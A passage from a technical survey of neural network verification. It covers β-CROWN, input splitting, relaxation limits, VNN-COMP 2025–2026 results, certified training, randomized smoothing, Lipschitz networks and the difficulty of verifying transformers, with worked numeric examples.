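With β1 = β2 = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, which closes the case. The other three cases work similarly. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, which are used to include constraints in an objective. β-CROWN improves the weights and slopes together by gradient ascent, so the whole calculation can still run on a graphics processor. Zhang compared verifiers on 300 queries from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. β-CROWN with branch and bound was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as older verifiers based on linear programming, but part of this gain comes from the hardware,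 because the older verifiers ran on ordinary processors.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also divide the input set. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) distinguishes propagators, which pass a set through the network, from partitioners, which cut the input set into smaller pieces. Any propagator can work with any partitioner. Smaller pieces give tighter limits l and u, so the lines fit the ReLUs more closely.

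For the small network, cutting the range of x1 into three parts is enough:

| Range of x1 | Limits of z1 and z2 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 2.4 |

All three bounds are below 2.5. But this method could never prove that y is at most 2, whereas ReLU splitting proved this with three cases. Any box around the corner (1, 1) contains points where z2 is positive and points where it is negative, so the upper line for r2 always leaves some error there, and the bound approaches 2 as the boxes shrink but never reaches it.

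Input splitting works with any activation function and suits networks with few inputs, which are common in control. It is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce 2^784 boxes. Everett also describes saving work by running the network on random inputs and splitting only the boxes whose computed output range extends beyond the observed outputs.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

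CROWN relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input. No method of this kind can give a better bound than a linear program with the triangle relaxation for every neuron. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the small network, the linear program and CROWN both give an upper bound of 3, so no choice of slopes could improve CROWN's bound. Zhang notes that α-CROWN sometimes gives better bounds than typical linear-programming verifiers. This is consistent with the barrier because α-CROWN tightens the limits of the hidden neurons, which those verifiers usually keep fixed.

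Multi-neuron relaxations avoid the barrier by constraining several ReLUs together. In the small network, |z1| + |z2| is at most 2 for every input in the square. Since ReLU(z) is never greater than |z|, we get:

```
r1 + r2  ≤  |z1| + |z2|  ≤  2
```

This one constraint proves the claim without any splitting. Finding such constraints for every group of neurons in a large network would take too long, so Shmuel and Katz do it only for a small selection. They choose the neurons by the same rules of thumb that verifiers use to decide where to split, since those rules identify the neurons with the loosest bounds. With this method, Marabou solved 49% more queries than its basic version and took 17% less time. The test networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers, and the comparison covered only bounding methods within Marabou, so it does not show how the method would perform in the fastest verifiers.

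Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove part of a relaxation without removing any real solution. A verifier can derive them from cases it has already closed. Suppose it has shown that y stays below 2.5 when both ReLUs are on. In the mixed-integer encoding, a1 and a2 are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", so any counterexample must satisfy a1 + a2 ≤ 1. The encoding also contains r1 ≤ 2·a1 and r2 ≤ 2·a2. Summing these two constraints gives y ≤ 2·(a1 + a2) ≤ 2, which closes all remaining cases at once. α,β-CROWN, the verifier built from the methods above, uses two procedures of this kind, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

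### How the tutorials teach these methods

Zhang's slides suit students who already train networks. He begins with attacks and explains that an attack gives an upper limit on the distance at which a classifier is robust, while a verifier gives a lower limit. He then works backwards through a three-layer network one matrix at a time. Zhang admits that CROWN is hard to understand, derive and implement for new kinds of network, so he presents auto_LiRPA, a library that lets users compute the bounds as easily as gradients. Students still need the derivation, however, to understand why a bound is loose.

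Everett's tutorial is for control engineers. It presents the range of possible outputs, robustness, and the smallest change that alters a label as versions of one optimisation problem. It states CROWN as a theorem without deriving it, and the reader learns mainly its inputs and outputs. The tutorial then applies the bounds to feedback loops, where errors accumulate from one time step to the next.

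The online guide is more useful for choosing between methods than for learning one. Its tables compare the methods' memory use, speed and typical tightness. Its formula for the triangle relaxation leaves out the constraint r ≥ z, so beginners should check it against another text.

A tutorial at ASE (2025), a software engineering conference, started from branch and bound and focused on the order in which a verifier visits subproblems. The presenters ranked subproblems by how likely they were to contain a counterexample and used search techniques such as Monte Carlo tree search. A good order can reveal a counterexample early, but it helps less when the claim is true, because the verifier then has to prove the claim for every subproblem anyway.

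The University of Illinois' *Course Schedule* for spring 2024, which is for a different course from CS 521, has the fullest sequence. Students learned DPLL, SMT solving and simplex before neural networks. Four lectures then covered integer and linear programming, CROWN, branch and bound with β-CROWN, and complete verifiers, in that order. Albarghouthi's Part 2 would prepare a reader well for those four lectures.

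### The verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 teams with 13 tools. That year's regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 queries.

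The organisers ran each tool on a rented cloud computer of roughly equal cost. The people who proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which were 20 seconds per query for small text classifiers, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 images and 116 seconds for aircraft collision avoidance. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. α,β-CROWN won both tracks:

| Tool | Regular queries solved | Share |
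|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% |

These shares depend heavily on which queries were chosen. Almost a third of the queries concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. The teams also supplied the settings for their own tools, so a less experienced user might solve fewer queries.

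SuperSimple is especially interesting for teaching. Kaulen wrote it as a small, well-documented baseline that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Simple methods can therefore refute most of the false claims, while proofs often need more. The individual benchmarks show the same pattern:

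| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN: proved, refuted | SuperSimple: proved, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139, 47 | 54, 38 |
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6, 6 | 0, 6 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25, 127 | 21, 126 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127, 33 | 0, 33 |

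SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so branching does not explain the whole difference. It also had no easy proofs to find on CIFAR-100, because the benchmark excludes images that CROWN alone can verify.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the aircraft networks in 2017, when one property took hours to check on many of them. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of about two minutes per query, and NeuralSAT solved 183. NeuralSAT keeps the structure of DPLL modulo theories and clause learning but checks each combination of choices with approximate bounds as well as linear programming, so readers of Albarghouthi will recognise much of its design.

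Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, in a count that includes missing counterexamples. But the competition can't detect every error. A verifier that reports a false claim as proved still receives points if no tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this problem, one with known answers and another with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

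The competition also adopted VNN-LIB 2.0, the revised specification format, which can refer to several networks and express non-linear conditions. This removes two of the limitations that Cordeiro and colleagues criticised in 2025. Every regular benchmark was available in the new format.

### How large the networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Some of its queries allow every pixel to change, but others allow only one, so network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Another benchmark joined image generators to networks that judge the images. These combined networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries.

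One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. Another contains 60 queries about image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Its author deliberately included queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, the tool solved 38 of the 60.

Control networks are usually much smaller, but the claims about them can be broader. The control systems benchmark in the table above requires verifiers to check whether a safety condition holds in every state within stated limits, rather than close to one example. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 queries. A separate competition covers controllers together with the machines they control. In 2026, four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, attempted its 12 benchmarks, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26*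 (2026). In these problems, a verifier has to bound the network's output again at every time step, starting from the approximate set of states it computed for the previous step.

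## Certified training and randomized smoothing

A robust network can still be almost impossible to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples. It classified 72% of the test images correctly even under a strong set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255. But α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Developers who want guarantees therefore often have to plan for them. They can train the network so that the bounds on its outputs stay tight, or run it on many noisy copies of each input, take the most common prediction, and derive a statistical guarantee from the counts.

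### The worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer for input x is when the correct label is y. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Albarghouthi explains this in the last technical chapter of his book. (His first formula there minimises the number of correct predictions, where it should minimise the number of wrong ones.) He then replaces the loss at x with the worst loss in the box around x:

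```
ordinary:  minimise the average of  L(θ, x, y)
robust:    minimise the average of  max L(θ, z, y)  over all z with |x − z| ≤ ε
```

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to approximate it. Adversarial training uses an attack to find a bad input in the box, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training uses a verifier to compute an upper bound. If the upper bound is small, the maximum is small too, whereas a small lower bound may only mean that the attack missed a worse input. Albarghouthi calls the robust objective "adversarial training", but later texts mostly use the term only for training with attacks.

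He gets the upper bound by adding the loss to the network's graph as one more node and passing intervals through the graph. Suppose the label is 1, the loss is (output − 1)², and the network predicts 1 whenever its output is at least 0.5. For an output of 0.9, the ordinary loss is 0.01. If the intervals show only that the output lies in [0.4, 1.1] over the box, the worst-case loss could be as high as (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. A bound below 0.25 would prove that the network predicts 1 everywhere in the box.

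### Gradient descent on a bound

Albarghouthi treats an interval rule as an ordinary function that takes two numbers, l and u, and returns two others, which he calls flattening. The flattened ReLU, for example, turns (l, u) into (max(0, l), max(0, u)). All the rules consist of sums, products, maxima and minima, so they have derivatives almost everywhere, and standard training software can compute how the upper bound changes with each weight.

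The small network shows what this does if we give it one adjustable weight, w:

```
z1 = x1 + w·x2
z2 = x1 − w·x2
y  = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
```

With w = 1, this is the original network. For every w from 0 to 1, the true maximum of y over the square is 2, but the interval bound is 2 + 2w. To make the claim "y never exceeds 2.5" provable, we can use the amount by which the bound exceeds 2.5 as the loss. Its derivative is 2, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 lowers w by 0.2 at each step:

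| w | Interval bound on y | CROWN bound on y | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

After four steps, intervals can prove a claim that was true from the start. Adversarial training would have left w at 1, because no input in the square violates the claim. The last column shows that making the proof possible has almost eliminated x2's effect on the network's output. If x2 carried useful information, accuracy would fall.

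Flattening also works for zonotopes, whose rules turn one list of coefficients into another. Albarghouthi says it fails for his polyhedra because they need a linear-programming solver, which training software cannot differentiate. The solver is a bigger obstacle than the polyhedra themselves. The optimum of a linear program has a derivative for most weights, but training would require solving an enormous number of these programs. CROWN's bounds are explicit formulas, so training can use them. CROWN-IBP computes intervals for the inner layers and CROWN bounds for the output.

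Interval training is hard to start because the bounds of a network with random weights can be too wide to guide training. Singh and colleagues describe the usual remedy of beginning with a tiny box and slowly enlarging it during training. Special starting weights can shorten this phase. Each step takes the same order of computation as a step of ordinary training, so researchers have used the method even on networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

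### Why loose bounds train well

Networks trained with interval bounds usually end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained with CROWN, even though CROWN's bound is lower in every row of the table. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research.

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations can make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN's rule for choosing a slope can cause such a discontinuity. Adding 0.1 to both z1 and z2, as in the comparison with zonotopes, gives a lower bound of −1.8 on y. If we subtract 0.1 instead, the rule switches to a slope of 0 and the bound is 0. The bound jumps as the added constant passes zero, and the derivative on either side does not reflect the jump. The interval bound stays at 0 throughout.

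Mao and colleagues showed that interval training makes a network better suited to interval analysis, while training with other relaxations does not. In the small example in the table, interval training lowers the interval bound from twice the true maximum to 20% above it. A bound that is loose for an ordinary network can therefore be tight for a network trained with it.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

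The interval bound still pushes the weights further than necessary. At w = 0.4, intervals cannot prove the claim but CROWN can, and the network responds twice as strongly to x2 as it does at w = 0.2. Since developers can run a strong verifier after training, the training loss does not have to be a sound bound. Recent methods use this freedom in different ways:

- SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates only a small box around it.
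- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest.
- MTL-IBP adds the two losses, as α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial loss in this sum. It uses an adversarially trained network as a "teacher" and trains a second network to match the teacher's probabilities even on attacked inputs. The interval loss often needs very little weight. In one of their experiments, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised ordinary accuracy, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

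These methods do not cover rotations. Singh and colleagues describe training for rotations that picks a random angle and propagates only a narrow range of angles around it. An angle is a single number, so a verifier can cover the full range by splitting it into many narrow ranges.

### The interval approximation theorem

Interval training is promising only if intervals can verify nontrivial networks. Albarghouthi reports a 2020 result, by Baader and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, showing that they can. If a network is robust in the l-infinity distance around some inputs but intervals fail to prove it, there is another network, as close to the original as we like, that intervals can prove robust. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid and other realistic activation functions.

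For a single box, a rewrite can be very simple. In the original small network, intervals allow y to reach 4. We can add one more ReLU:

```
y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y)
```

On the square, y never exceeds 2, so the extra ReLU leaves the output unchanged and y′ = y. But interval analysis now gives [−2, 2] for 2 − y, [0, 2] after the ReLU, and [0, 2] for y′, which is exact. The extra ReLU does not help with smaller boxes. For example, when x1 lies between −1 and 0, the true maximum is 1, but interval analysis still gives 2. The theorem requires one network that works around all the chosen inputs.

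The new network can be extremely large. A general construction could lay a grid over the input space and add neurons that reproduce the function near each grid point. With ten points per coordinate, two inputs need 100 grid points, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST image need 10^784. Albarghouthi, citing Wang and colleagues, says that the construction is "likely exponential" in the size of the domain, but he does not explain why. The grid example makes this growth plausible but does not rule out a smaller construction. The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the new network.

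### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes how we use a network without changing the network itself. To classify x, we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, run the network, and repeat this many times. We then return the label the network outputs most often. This approximates the smoothed classifier, which is defined to return the label the network is most likely to output when noise is added to x.

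Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the winning label A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up B. If an attacker moves x by an l2 distance d, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it. We want to know how far pA can fall.

We know the total probability of the region where the network answers A, but not its shape. In the worst case, the region lies entirely behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move, because the points furthest behind lose the largest share of their probability as the cloud moves away. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) Measured along the direction of the move, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from x, and the move shifts the centre of the cloud towards it by d. The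 same argument in reverse limits how much B can gain:

```
probability of A after the move  ≥  Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )
probability of B after the move  ≤  Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ )
```

A still wins as long as the first expression is larger than the second. Since Φ always increases, we can compare what is inside the brackets, which gives the certified radius:

```
d  <  (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )
```

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. At a distance of 1, A would still get at least 63% of the votes. For an MNIST image, the radius covers turning one black pixel white but not brightening every pixel by 0.1.

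More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but makes the images harder to recognise, which weakens the vote. One solution is to remove the noise before classification. For ImageNet, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, then uses an existing classifier whose ordinary accuracy is 88.6%. Smoothing needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works with any architecture, including networks far too large for the verifiers in the previous sections. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to language models.

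### What the vote costs and guarantees

Nobody knows pA exactly, so we have to estimate it from a sample and allow for bad luck. Suppose we accept a 0.1% risk of overestimating pA. If all n copies vote for A, the lower limit for pA is 0.001^(1/n), and pB can be at most 1 − pA. With σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Copies, all voting for A | Lower limit for pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
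| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Establishing that pA is at least 0.99 takes 688 unanimous votes. Each further increase in the radius needs far more votes, so the noise level limits the radius in practice. With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 0.95. This fits the MNIST results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), where all the listed methods have zero certified accuracy at that noise level for radii of 1 and above.

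Albarghouthi describes the result as a network that is "robust with a high probability", which is easy to misread. The probability refers to whether the lower limit for pA is correct. If it is, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every perturbation within the radius, not just for most of them. With a 0.1% risk of a wrong limit per image, a test of 10,000 images could be expected to produce up to ten certificates based on one. A sound verifier has no such error rate, apart from bugs and rounding.

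The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still be easy to fool. A deployed system has to take a vote over noisy copies of every input it classifies, and a small sample of copies can return a different label from the one that would win with infinitely many.

### Networks with a limited slope

A developer can avoid both the search and the vote by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Albarghouthi mentions the idea in one paragraph. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on it.

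For the small network and the l2 distance, L is 2, because y = 2·x1 when both ReLUs are on and y never changes faster than that. At (0.7, 0.7), the label changes from "high" to "low" only if y falls by 0.4, from 1.4 to 1, so the input must move by at least 0.4/2 = 0.2. The true distance to the nearest "low" input is 0.28, so the certified radius is valid but smaller than it could be. When a classifier has several scores, Brau and colleagues divide the gap between the top two by √2·L. In both cases, a single run of the network gives the radius.

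Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid value, and for the small network it gives exactly √2 × √2 = 2. In an ordinary deep network, the product is usually far too large, so the certificates are tiny. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, often orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length.

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion. They update each matrix by multiplying it by a near-rotation, so it stays almost orthogonal, and they correct the remaining error once per epoch (one pass through the training data). They also replace convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts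 of part of the data. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee at the stated distance. The table compares interval-based methods with two Lipschitz networks, SortNet and BRONet. The BRONet figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the others from Melis and colleagues.

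| Method | Data | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Interval training | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
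| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | l2 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | l2 108/255 | 81.6% | 42.5% |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet | l-infinity 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Training for these guarantees substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. AD-CERT's networks are less accurate than their teachers by 9.5 percentage points at 2/255 and 19.9 at 8/255. The teachers had already given up some accuracy for robustness, so the loss compared with ordinary training is probably larger. According to Singh and colleagues, proofs for networks from purely certified training leave out meaningless image features but also some meaningful ones. Proofs for networks from mixed training keep more of the meaningful features.

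BRONet's 70.6% does not show that it is more robust than AD-CERT, because the two results were measured at different distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing them all by 2/255 moves it an l2 distance of about 111/255. BRONet's certified accuracy falls to 42.5% at 108/255. When attackers could change every value by 8/255, BRONet classified 21% of the images correctly.

On the full ImageNet collection, LipNeXt improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an l2 distance of 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a distance of 1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Results for smoothing are harder to compare with these because they also depend on the noise level and the number of votes.

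Small differences between the interval methods deserve little trust. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers commonly choose training settings using test-set results. In their experiments, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when the settings were chosen on separate images. They also searched for good settings in the same way for each method and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. No method was best everywhere. SABR tended to give higher ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy, and at 8/255 plain interval training was still competitive.

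### Where students can learn each approach

Albarghouthi's book focuses on deterministic methods. It explains interval training in enough detail for a student to program it, but gives no formula for smoothing. Singh and colleagues cover interval training in much more depth, including SABR, TAPS and the combined losses, but their contents list has no section on smoothing. They mention Lipschitz networks only briefly, and warn that architectures built for one property may suit others less well.

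Courses treat the two approaches more evenly. In 2024, ETH Zurich gave certified training and randomized smoothing a week each. The outline in the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) puts smoothing directly after adversarial training and before preconditions, solvers and intervals. This order works because the derivation of smoothing requires only the normal distribution, not knowledge of a network's internals.

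## Why transformers and large language models are hard to verify

Large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector. Verifiers have good methods for affine steps and ReLUs, but a transformer also multiplies and divides uncertain quantities by one another. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), transformer verification is still at a very early stage.

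### How self-attention works

Self-attention lets each token's vector take in information from the other tokens. Bollig defines an attention head by three matrices, Q, K and V. To update a token with vector x, the head computes a query Qx. For every token i in the sequence, with vector zi, it also computes a key K·zi and a value V·zi. It then combines them:

```
score_i  = (query · key_i) / √(length of the key)
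weight_i = e^score_i / (sum of e^score over all tokens)
output   = sum of weight_i · value_i
```

The second line is the softmax function. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

A very small head shows what a verifier has to deal with. Suppose there are two tokens, each represented by a single number, and Q = K = V = 1. For the first token, the head computes:

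```
a1 = x1·x1
a2 = x1·x2
(p1, p2) = softmax(a1, a2)
y  = p1·x1 + p2·x2
```

If x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, the weights p1 and p2 are 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 2 = 1.73. In a ReLU network, training fixes the number that multiplies each input, but here p1 and p2 depend on the inputs.

### Products of two uncertain quantities

When x lies between −1 and 1, the interval rule for x·x multiplies [−1, 1] by [−1, 1] and returns [−1, 1]. The true range is [0, 1], because a square is never negative. The rule treats the two factors as if one could be −1 while the other is 1.

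Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, call such operations cross-nonlinearities. They occur in the scores, in softmax and in the final weighted sum, but not in feed-forward networks. A verifier can enclose a product between planes. If x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy, then (x − lx)·(y − ly) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives the first line below, and the other three lines follow in the same way:

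```
x·y ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly
x·y ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy
x·y ≤ ly·x + ux·y − ux·ly
x·y ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy
```

These planes help when the product appears together with one of its factors. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, interval bounds give an upper bound of 1 for x·y − x. The last line gives x·y ≤ x, so the difference is at most 0, which is its true maximum.

The planes do not help with x·x on [−1, 1]. The two lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, which both equal −1 at x = 0. Like the interval rule, they do not use the fact that the two factors are equal. Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem, because the interval rule alone gives [0, 1] on each half. But a real attention head has far too many products for a verifier to split them all. For a text of 50 tokens and keys of length 64, one head computes 2,500 scores, which contain 160,000 products.

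Shi and colleagues therefore wanted bounds that need little computation for each product. An earlier method searched for good planes by gradient descent, which they considered too slow for self-attention, so they derived explicit formulas. They also pass linear bounds forwards through the self-attention layers and use the results when they substitute backwards through the other layers.

### Softmax and layer normalisation

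For the two-token head, suppose x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds both scores within [−1, 1] and the weight p1 between 0.12 and 0.88. But p1 is never below 0.44, because both scores contain x1 and so cannot vary independently. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.76, 1.76] for the output y, but the true range is [−1, 1], because y is a weighted average of x1 and x2 and cannot lie outside their range.

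One way to relax softmax is to treat its steps separately. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a tangent lies below it and the line joining its two ends lies above it. For a between −1 and 1, with the upper line rounded up, this gives:

```
1 + a  ≤  e^a  ≤  1.55 + 1.18·a
```

The graph of 1/x also bends upwards for positive x, so the same method works for the division. But each step adds error, and the separate bounds no longer guarantee that the weights add up to 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a verifier that adds this condition back as a constraint. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead derives bounds for softmax as a whole.

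*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises softmax exactly over a box of scores. When the values are fixed, raising one token's score pulls the softmax-weighted average of the values towards that token's value. The average is therefore largest when every token with an above-average value has its highest possible score and every other token has its lowest. With the n tokens sorted by value, only n − 1 of the box's 2^n corners need checking.

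If the values vary too, the verifier can use their upper limits. In the two-token head both limits are 1, so the average is at most 1, which is the true maximum. But the method is exact only for this step, because it assumes that scores and values can vary independently, whereas in a transformer both come from the same tokens.

Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation, which is itself uncertain. For a vector with two entries, the result is always 1 for the larger entry and −1 for the smaller, so (1.01, 1) becomes (1, −1), but (0.99, 1) becomes (−1, 1). Real networks add a small constant before dividing, which turns this jump into a very steep slope. Bollig's definitions make the normalisation optional, though he notes that it greatly helps training.

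### Depth and generated text

A transformer stacks many such layers, so the bounds from one layer become the ranges of both factors in the next layer's products. The largest error of the planes that bound a product is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Doubling both widths quadruples this error, whereas doubling the limits of a ReLU's input only doubles its error. Softmax keeps the weights between 0 and 1 however loose the bounds on the scores are, but that range alone gives the verifier no information about a weight.

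Generating text adds a loop around the whole network. In Bollig's definition, the transformer reads the input and a start symbol and produces one token. It then reads the input again together with that token, produces the next one, and continues until it produces an end symbol. If it never produces one, the output is undefined. Feed-forward networks always produce an output because they have no loops of unknown length.

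Choosing the highest-scoring token also introduces a jump, since a tiny change in the scores can change which token is chosen. When the bounds can't show that one token scores highest for all permitted inputs, the verifier has to follow several continuations. If three tokens remain possible at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion continuations. Many language models instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can give different answers.

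### Replacing words with synonyms

A classifier that reads a text and returns one label avoids this loop. Albarghouthi teaches language robustness on such a classifier, which judges whether a film review is positive. For a review c with label y, he defines a set S of permitted synonyms for each word, including the word itself:

```
{ x_i in S(c_i) for every position i }
r ← f(x)
{ class(r) = y }
```

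This precondition allows only finitely many reviews, but testing them all is impractical. Five choices for each of 20 words give about 95 trillion versions. Albarghouthi therefore represents each position by the interval from the smallest to the largest number among the synonyms allowed there. If "amazing" is 0.80, "outstanding" 0.85 and "superb" 0.78, the interval is [0.78, 0.85]. The verifier then continues as it would for an image.

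In practice, a word is a vector with many coordinates, so the verifier needs one interval for each coordinate. The intervals are narrow only if synonyms have similar vectors, as they usually do in word embeddings learned from text. Albarghouthi warns that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad if the vectors are arbitrary.

A proof for the whole box covers every permitted substitution, but a failed proof is hard to interpret because most points in the box don't correspond to any word, and the box may contain words that aren't permitted substitutions. If "dreadful" had the value 0.82, it would lie between "amazing" and "outstanding", and the verifier would have to prove that the model classifies a review as positive even when it calls the film "dreadful". Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close together.

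The guarantee also depends on the list of synonyms. It does not cover typing errors, changes in word order or paraphrases, and a synonym taken from a thesaurus may change the meaning of the sentence.

### The gap between vectors and meanings

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies whole sentences, using an embedding function to turn each one into a single vector. Its main example is a chatbot that has to recognise when a user asks whether it is human, as proposed laws would require. People can ask this in a nearly unlimited number of ways, so testing a list of questions is not enough.

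The simplest approach draws a small ball around each known question's vector and proves that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the ball. Smaller balls are easier to verify but may contain no other sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured both how easily the balls could be verified and how many other sentences they contained, and found that improving one made the other worse.

A verified region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. One example starts with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding places both sentences in the same verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify the second one. Users can't easily check for this, because the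 embedding function has no inverse that would list the sentences in a region.

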